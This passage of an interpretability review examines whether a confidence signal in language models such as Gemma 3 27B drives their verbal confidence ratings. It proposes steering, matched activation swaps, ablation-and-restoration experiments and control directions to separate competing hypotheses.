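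The low cosine that Miao and Ungar found also seems to favour separate signals, but it is weak evidence by itself. If two neurons always have the same activity, and one probe reads the first neuron while another reads the second, the probes always agree even though their weight vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have a cosine of zero. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two unrelated vectors also usually have a cosine near zero.

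Their follow-up tests are more convincing. They removed ten directions, which left the accuracy probe with almost no usable information, yet the verbal-confidence probe kept 96–99% of its performance. Duplicated information would not have survived this removal. The separation isn't complete, since the most closely related combinations of the two signals had a correlation of up to 0.40. It also depends on the task. With directions measured as differences between averages, the cosine between accuracy and verbal confidence reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and −0.63 when it also solved the problem.

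Braun and colleagues tested two signals in three larger reasoning models: a readout of doubt taken when the model finishes reasoning, and the average entropy of its token probabilities. Among responses of similar length, each signal had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.69. Multiplying the two gave 0.68 to 0.71, better than either alone in all three models. This suggests that each contains information the other lacks, although combining two noisy measurements of the same variable would also improve the result. Without controlling for length, the product did worse than the readout alone in one model.

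The measures diverge further over a conversation. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tracked four measures in Qwen2.5-7B as a user replied to its answers. Verbal confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy was steady or rising. The likelihood of the answer's tokens often rose over the same turns. A correctness probe fitted to the first answers rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one. The probability the model assigned to its answer being true, when asked, hardly changed except when the user proposed a wrong answer. Tran argues that measures that respond to different events can't all estimate one underlying confidence. The results do show that the four measures can't all track one variable faithfully, but they could still be heavily distorted measures of one. For instance, repeating an answer makes its tokens more likely regardless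 of the model's confidence. Tran did no steering, and the probe result did not hold up on new questions in four of the other models.

Steering gives a more direct test, because changing a shared variable should change every output that depends on it. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* compares a "commit" direction with a verbal-confidence direction. Steering along the commit direction changed confidence ratings by less than one point on average, on a scale from 0 to 9, at every starting level of confidence. Steering along the verbal-confidence direction lowered them by more than two points at almost every level. Kumaran, however, had found that steering along a verbal-confidence direction changed Gemma's later choice to commit or abstain.

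These results are compatible if a signal for verbal confidence influences the decision to commit, but a later signal for commitment doesn't influence the confidence rating. They may also concern different decisions, since committing to an answer during reasoning isn't the same as deciding whether to show it to a user. Either way, partly separate signals with some shared input fit the evidence better than a single variable. The signal that most strongly changes a model's stated confidence may therefore not be the one that best tracks whether its answer is right.

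## Experiments that would tell these views apart

Earlier experiments used many of the right methods, but on different models, questions and behaviours, so a control in one doesn't rule out alternative explanations for the results of another. Researchers could test more decisively whether the signal at the newline after Gemma's answer drives its confidence by applying all of these methods to the same model and the same questions. Gemma 3 27B suits this because Kumaran and colleagues have already found the token and the layers where interventions change its confidence ratings.

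### Choosing the claim and the outcome

Researchers first need to decide whether they think the signal drives verbal confidence, abstention, token probabilities or calibration, because evidence about one may not hold for another. In Tran's conversations where a user tried to persuade the model to change its answer, calibration error fell from 0.50 to 0.38 for verbal confidence but rose from 0.23 to 0.41 for the likelihood of the answer's tokens. The fall was not a real improvement, because average stated confidence stayed about 0.3 below accuracy.

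A signal at the newline can't affect the probabilities of the answer's tokens, because Gemma has already written the answer. The main claim could instead be that the signal makes Gemma's ratings higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A second claim could be that the signal affects whether Gemma keeps or withholds its answer.

Before they start, the researchers should also write down the doses, the number of questions and the results that would refute each claim. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* did this for a training experiment, so readers can tell that the negative result came from the planned analysis and the positive result from a later one.

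### An outcome that depended on the probe

*Reading the Room* (Aadithiyan, 2026) reports a careful experiment that was almost certain to succeed. It used a small version of DreamerV3, a system that learns to predict what will happen next in its environment, on simulated control tasks such as swinging a pole upright on a cart. The network keeps a running state $h$ of 256 numbers, from which a probe could detect when the network had been predicting badly. A count of recent surprising steps, with older steps counting less, accounted for 80% of the variance in the probe's score.

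To test whether the network used this confusion signal, Aadithiyan edited the state in two ways. Removing the activity along the signal's direction $v$ lowered the probe's score by 0.586, while removing activity along 50 random directions changed it by 0.001 on average. Replacing the activity along $v$ with the value from a real state that had the opposite level of confusion but was otherwise similar lowered the score by 0.761. The drop from removing this activity held in all five networks that Aadithiyan trained from scratch.

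The second edit uses natural values, and few studies repeat an intervention in five separately trained networks. But the main outcome was the probe's own score. If the probe computes $p = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b)$ and $v$ points along $w$, then

$$h' = h - (v^{\top}h)\,v \quad\Rightarrow\quad w^{\top}h' = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p' = \sigma(b).$$

The edit gives every state the same score, whether or not anything else in the network reads $v$. A random direction in 256 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/16 with $v$, so editing along it was bound to change the score very little.

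A second outcome was whether the system checked a real observation or kept relying on its imagined future. This also depended on the probe, because Aadithiyan determined it by applying a threshold to the probe's score. Even so, the effect was distinguishable from that of random directions in only three of the five networks. About half of the change in the score remained ten steps later, so the network carried the edit forward. But a recurrent network carries much of its state forward, including information it may never use.

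The edit had no clear effect on the outcomes that didn't depend on the probe. It changed the accuracy of the imagined future and the reconstruction of the next observation no more than random edits did, and next-step prediction error did not clearly change in any of the five networks. Aadithiyan concludes that the network uses the signal, though not for short-term prediction. The evidence supports only the claim that the network doesn't use it for short-term prediction. It would have been better to measure the spread of the network's own predictions, which should widen if the network uses the signal to become less certain. For Gemma, the outcome has to be a rating or a decision that the model itself produces.

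### Finding the direction

The researchers need three separate sets of questions, as Miao and Ungar used: one to find the direction, one to choose the layer and dose, and one for the final test. They could find the direction on trivia questions with Gemma's ten verbal classes, then test it, without refitting, on mathematics problems, on ratings from 0 to 100 and on the choice to withhold an answer. A direction that works only with the original classes may just make phrases such as "Almost certain" more likely.

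An average difference includes everything that differs between the two groups of examples. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, reduced this problem by changing only one part of each question. For instance, they would ask who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, then who wrote an invented novel. In Qwen3-4B, directions from 64 such pairs changed abstention more than directions from unrelated sets of questions. However, they tested these directions on questions built the same way, so the results don't show whether the directions work on other kinds of questions.

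Confidence doesn't allow such neat pairs, but the researchers can compare high and low ratings within groups of similar questions:

$$v \;\propto\; \sum_g \left(\bar a_{\text{high},g} - \bar a_{\text{low},g}\right).$$

Each group $g$ contains answers with the same format, the same correctness and about the same difficulty, measured by how often Gemma gets the question right over repeated attempts. Kumaran and colleagues partly controlled for these differences by using only correct answers. Including wrong answers would show whether the same direction also separates high from low ratings when Gemma is mistaken.

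Confidently wrong answers and doubtful right ones are especially useful in these experiments because they separate whether an answer is correct from whether the model judges it to be correct. The two usually agree, so a probe trained on one may be detecting the other. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) distinguishes them, and also cautions that the model's judgement may reflect familiarity or a general response policy.

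### Swaps between matched questions

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that successful steering shows that a vector can control a model, but that further evidence is needed to show that the vector is a variable the model computes with. Swaps can provide some of that evidence because they use values the model produced itself.

In their swaps, Kumaran and colleagues matched the two questions for length but not for difficulty or correctness. A stricter version would use four kinds of donor for each question, combining high or low confidence with a right or wrong answer. It would also move only the activity along $v$ from donor $j$ to recipient $i$:

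$$h_i' = h_i + \left(v^{\top}h_j - v^{\top}h_i\right)v.$$

If $R$ is the recipient's average rating with each kind of donor, the effect of the donor's confidence is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(R_{\text{high, right}} - R_{\text{low, right}}) + (R_{\text{high, wrong}} - R_{\text{low, wrong}})\right].$$

This compares equally correct donors, with same-confidence donors again as the control. The researchers should also run the reverse swap, replacing everything at the newline except the activity along $v$. If the ratings still follow the donor, the newline also carries confidence in other directions.

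Researchers can match topic and difficulty exactly by sampling several answers to the same question, some right and some wrong, and swapping activity between them. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example of why this matters. Suppose a model answers one question correctly nine times out of ten and another only once out of ten. If every answer to the first question gets a score of 1 and every answer to the second gets 0, the AUROC over all 20 answers is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5. The score separates the easier question from the harder one but can't separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Such a signal could pass a test that swaps activity between questions, but swapping it between answers to the same question should have no effect.

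### Changing the level and changing the differences

Steering doses should be measured in a unit that shows how they compare with the model's natural activity. *Represented but misread* (2026), which examines how models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text, used standard deviations of activity along the steered direction and tested doses from 1 to 6 both ways. If such activity follows a bell curve, 90% of natural values lie within 1.64 standard deviations of the average, so the largest doses would push most inputs far outside the usual range. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) recommends stating doses as a fraction of the length of the residual stream vector. That allows comparisons between models, but doesn't show whether the resulting activity along the direction is within its usual range.

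For Gemma, the researchers could use doses of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 standard deviations in both directions. They should limit the resulting value as well as the dose, because adding 1.5 to a question whose value is already 1.5 raises it to 3.

Uniform steering shows whether the signal affects the level of confidence. To test the main claim, the researchers also need to change how much the signal differs between questions. If $\bar h$ is the average activity at the newline, they can use

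$$h' = h + (k-1)\left[v^{\top}(h-\bar h)\right]v.$$

At $k=1$ nothing changes. At $k=0.5$ each question keeps half of its distance from the average along $v$, at $k=0$ the differences between questions along $v$ disappear, and at $k=-1$ they reverse. The factor $k$ works like the dose $\lambda$ that Ahmad and colleagues defined for pairs of statements, but it doesn't require matched pairs.

The researchers would then measure the slope of confidence on correctness, which is the average confidence on right answers minus the average confidence on wrong ones. The table applies the new intervention to the earlier example of 100 questions, assuming the signal is the only source of differences in confidence.

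| $k$ | Confidence on the easy and hard halves | Slope | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| −1 | 0.5 and 0.9 | −0.19 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

Halving the signal halves the slope but leaves AUROC unchanged. AUROC is still needed because the slope also shrinks when a model merely uses a narrower range of ratings. The Brier score shows whether the ratings have become more or less useful as probabilities.

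With 2,000 questions like these, the standard error of the slope would be about 0.01. Even if self-repair hid 70% of the effect of setting $k$ to 0, the slope would still fall by 0.06, which the researchers could easily detect.

When Gemma rates an answer it has already given, an intervention at the newline can't change whether that answer is correct. In the abstention task, the researchers can measure accuracy on the answers Gemma keeps. They should also put some unrelated questions after the newline to check that the intervention hasn't made Gemma worse in general.

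### Controls strong enough to matter

Random directions of equal length are the usual control for steering, but they are easy to outperform because even a long push in a random direction may barely change the model's output. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) used a fairer control when testing a direction meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users who are wrong. It compared that direction with three kinds of random direction, adjusting each so that it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount.

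The real direction had an effect of 4.23. None of 320 fully random directions had an effect that large, and neither did any of 320 random directions from the part of the space where activity varies most. The researchers built a third set of 320 directions from the same pairs of examples as the real direction, but chose at random which member of each pair to subtract. Four of these had a larger effect than the real direction, and the real direction failed the planned test against this set.

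But this control was contaminated, because a quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. The four that outperformed the real direction had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with it. The fully random directions had the opposite weakness, since nearly all were at right angles to the real one. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how closely each control resembles the direction being tested.

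The number of random directions also limits the strength of the evidence. With 50, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. Luo and colleagues calculated that 100 of each kind would still be too few to meet a threshold of 0.01 corrected for three comparisons, which would take at least 299.

Controls like these sometimes give similar results. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), the average steering effect over 109 settings was 0.124. The effect was close to zero for three kinds of control: random directions of the same length, directions from shuffled labels, and directions that disrupted unrelated text by the same amount.

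Training experiments need the same kind of control. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) found that training a model using directions that represent ambiguity improved its calibration. Training with random directions instead also improved calibration, but by less. Without that comparison, readers would have attributed the whole improvement to the ambiguity directions.

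Another control is the token after the newline. The researchers could measure how much later tokens attend to this token and to the newline. If the newline receives much more attention, they could add a control token that receives about as much.

Steering along directions for other variables would test whether the effect is specific to confidence. Plausible alternatives include topic familiarity, positive sentiment, answer length and refusal. If the effect is specific, familiarity and confidence should show a double dissociation, in which steering along the familiarity direction changes Gemma's judgement of how well known a topic is more than it changes the confidence rating, and steering along the confidence direction does the reverse.

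Itai and colleagues' results show why refusal belongs on this list. They found separate directions for abstaining because a question was ambiguous, because it concerned something invented, and because it was harmful. The directions overlapped only slightly, with cosines of 0.09 to 0.19 at the most effective layers. Yet pushing Qwen3-4B away from refusing harmful requests also led it to make up an actress in answer to a question about a character it had not recognised. An experimenter who measured only abstention on factual questions might have mistaken this refusal direction for a confidence direction.

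Finally, the researchers need a manipulation that should work, so that they can interpret a null result. Luo and colleagues used a direction for continuing English text in French, which passed all their tests in two models. For Gemma, researchers could add a sentence of evidence for or against the answer to the prompt. If that sentence changes the ratings and their slope but the intervention at the newline doesn't, a lack of sensitivity probably doesn't explain the null result.

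### Removing backups and restoring the signal

Even a well-controlled ablation can have a small effect because of self-repair. The researchers can estimate self-repair by running the ablation at $k=0$ twice, once with everything free to respond and once with later components frozen at their original values. In the frozen run, they should freeze everything after the newline except the attention heads that carry the signal to the rating, since freezing those heads would block that route. The difference in slope loss between the two runs is the amount of self-repair.

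This figure depends on which components the researchers freeze, since some may normally help produce the rating. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a component's measured effect in activation patching includes its interactions with other components. In GPT-2, some components that mattered only under certain conditions looked unimportant, and others looked more important than they were.

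Suspected backups need a direct test. In Gemma, they include the last token of the answer and the instructions between the newline and the rating. Researchers should ablate the newline before looking for backups, because backups may seem unimportant in an intact model. When Gong and colleagues ranked attention heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, the ranking separated the known backups from other heads with an AUROC of only 0.60.

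Let $E_A$ and $E_B$ be the losses from ablating the newline and a suspected backup separately, and $E_{AB}$ the loss from ablating both. The interaction is

$$I = E_{AB} - E_A - E_B.$$

A positive $I$ means that each of the two matters more when the other is missing. In Kumaran and colleagues' error-detection experiment, the interaction between the newline and the last answer token at layer 27 was at least 0.45, more than half of the combined loss in $d'$. Ahmad and colleagues saw a similar excess in models where two neurons carried most of the verdict. Slightly weakening both neurons changed the contributions of later units by more than the sum of the changes from weakening each alone. They attribute this to the signal that the untouched neuron still carries when only one is weakened.

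The last step is to restore only the signal that the researchers think matters. If they erased the activity along $v$ and put it back in the same place, they would simply recreate the original run. A more informative test replaces all the activity at the newline with its average, ablates the backups, and then restores only the part along $v$:

$$h_{\text{restored}} = \bar h + \left[v^{\top}(h-\bar h)\right]v.$$

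The researchers measure how much of the lost slope returns and compare this with how much returns when they restore all of the newline's activity. If restoring $v$ alone recovers nearly as much, the direction contains most of the confidence information that the newline supplies. Restoring an equal amount along another direction should recover little of the slope. Using the value from a different question with the same confidence should work about as well as the original, because only the confidence should matter.

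### Predictions of five hypotheses

| Hypothesis | Natural doses | Matched swaps | Ablation and restoration | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The signal drives calibrated ratings | Ratings move both ways, and the slope changes with $k$ | Ratings follow the donor's confidence | The slope falls, then recovers when the signal returns | The slope stays the same at every $k$, even without the backups |
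| The signal is a by-product | No change | The donor's confidence makes no difference | No change, with or without the backups | Ratings follow the donor's confidence |
| The signal is permissive | No orderly change | The donor's confidence makes no difference | Zero ablation disorganises ratings, mean ablation doesn't, and any typical value restores them | Ratings rise and fall with the dose |
| It is an output-level answer-or-abstain direction | Abstention changes but ratings don't | Abstention follows the donor but ratings don't | Abstention changes but the slope of the ratings doesn't | Ratings change when Gemma can't abstain |
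| It is one of several redundant signals | Small changes, which grow when the copies change too | Ratings partly follow the donor | Little effect alone, more than the sum with the backups | Removing it adds nothing once the backups are gone |

These predictions assume that the controls worked. A mixed result is also possible. If steering moves the ratings but changing $k$ doesn't affect their slope, the signal may set Gemma's general level of confidence without helping it distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the ratings follow the donor's correctness more than the donor's confidence, the newline may store evidence about the answer that Gemma later converts into a rating.

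A by-product and a redundant signal with undiscovered backups are the hardest pair to separate, because ablation has no effect in either case. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the connections that four models used to tell animate from inanimate things, then searched again for such connections and found almost nothing. That makes a compact backup unlikely, but doesn't exclude one spread over a large part of the network. Swaps may help separate the two cases in Gemma, since a redundant signal can still shift the ratings when it conflicts with its copies. But if Gemma relies on many copies, changing one may have no effect.

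Changing the signal within its normal range gives the same results whether it is a by-product or permissive. The results differ only when researchers push the signal far below that range, where any effect might come from disruption unrelated to the signal's usual role. If several ways of lowering the signal had the same effect, and equally disruptive controls had none, that would favour a permissive role but not settle the matter.

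Near the end of the network, where a confidence signal has to become a word or number, an output-level direction is easy to mistake for a driver. The researchers can separate the two by changing the labels. In one prompt, "A" could mean that Gemma keeps its answer and "B" that it withholds it, with the reverse in another. They could also assign letters to the confidence classes in a random order. A direction that only promotes particular tokens would then have inconsistent effects across labellings. A direction that makes Gemma more likely to withhold answers in general would still have consistent effects, but it should also change how often Gemma refuses harmful requests, a decision for which confidence in the facts is mostly irrelevant.

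A signal can drive the ratings and still be one of several redundant signals, since each copy can drive them. The practical difference is how much the ratings depend on this particular signal. The researchers should report the effects of ablating it alone and together with the others, instead of choosing between the two labels.

### What animal and model experiments can borrow from each other

Much of this design is impossible in an animal, because researchers can't rerun a trial, set activity along one direction to an exact value, hold every later area at its original activity, or test hundreds of random directions. *Represented but misread* describes another operation with no counterpart in brains: joining the early layers of a model from one stage of training to the later layers from another. This can show whether training changed a signal or the way later layers read it.

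Researchers can approximate some parts by silencing two brain areas separately and together, stimulating at several currents, and testing more than one behaviour. Repeating the odour experiment this way, with a second confidence-based task and an early and a late measure of accuracy, would rule out several explanations of the original result.

Model researchers often skip precautions that are common in neuroscience. Katz and colleagues recorded near each injection to confirm that the neurons were silent. Model researchers know that they changed the target, but they should still measure how much of the change survives in later layers, since the network may cancel it before it affects the rating. The evidence added to Gemma's prompt would serve as a control, like the real motion in Fetsch and colleagues' experiment. Stolyarova and colleagues silenced a second region that affected waiting differently.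 A second model component that changes the level of confidence but not its slope would be an equally useful comparison.

Animal studies also usually report results from several individuals, whereas most experiments on language models use one set of trained weights. Testing that model on thousands of questions gives a precise average for it, but doesn't show whether another training run would have produced the same mechanism. Aadithiyan could do five training runs because the network had only about 12 million parameters. Repeating the experiment in models from several developers, as Ahmad and colleagues did with four, takes less compute than retraining a large model. If the results differ, though, the cause could be the models' design, their training data or chance.
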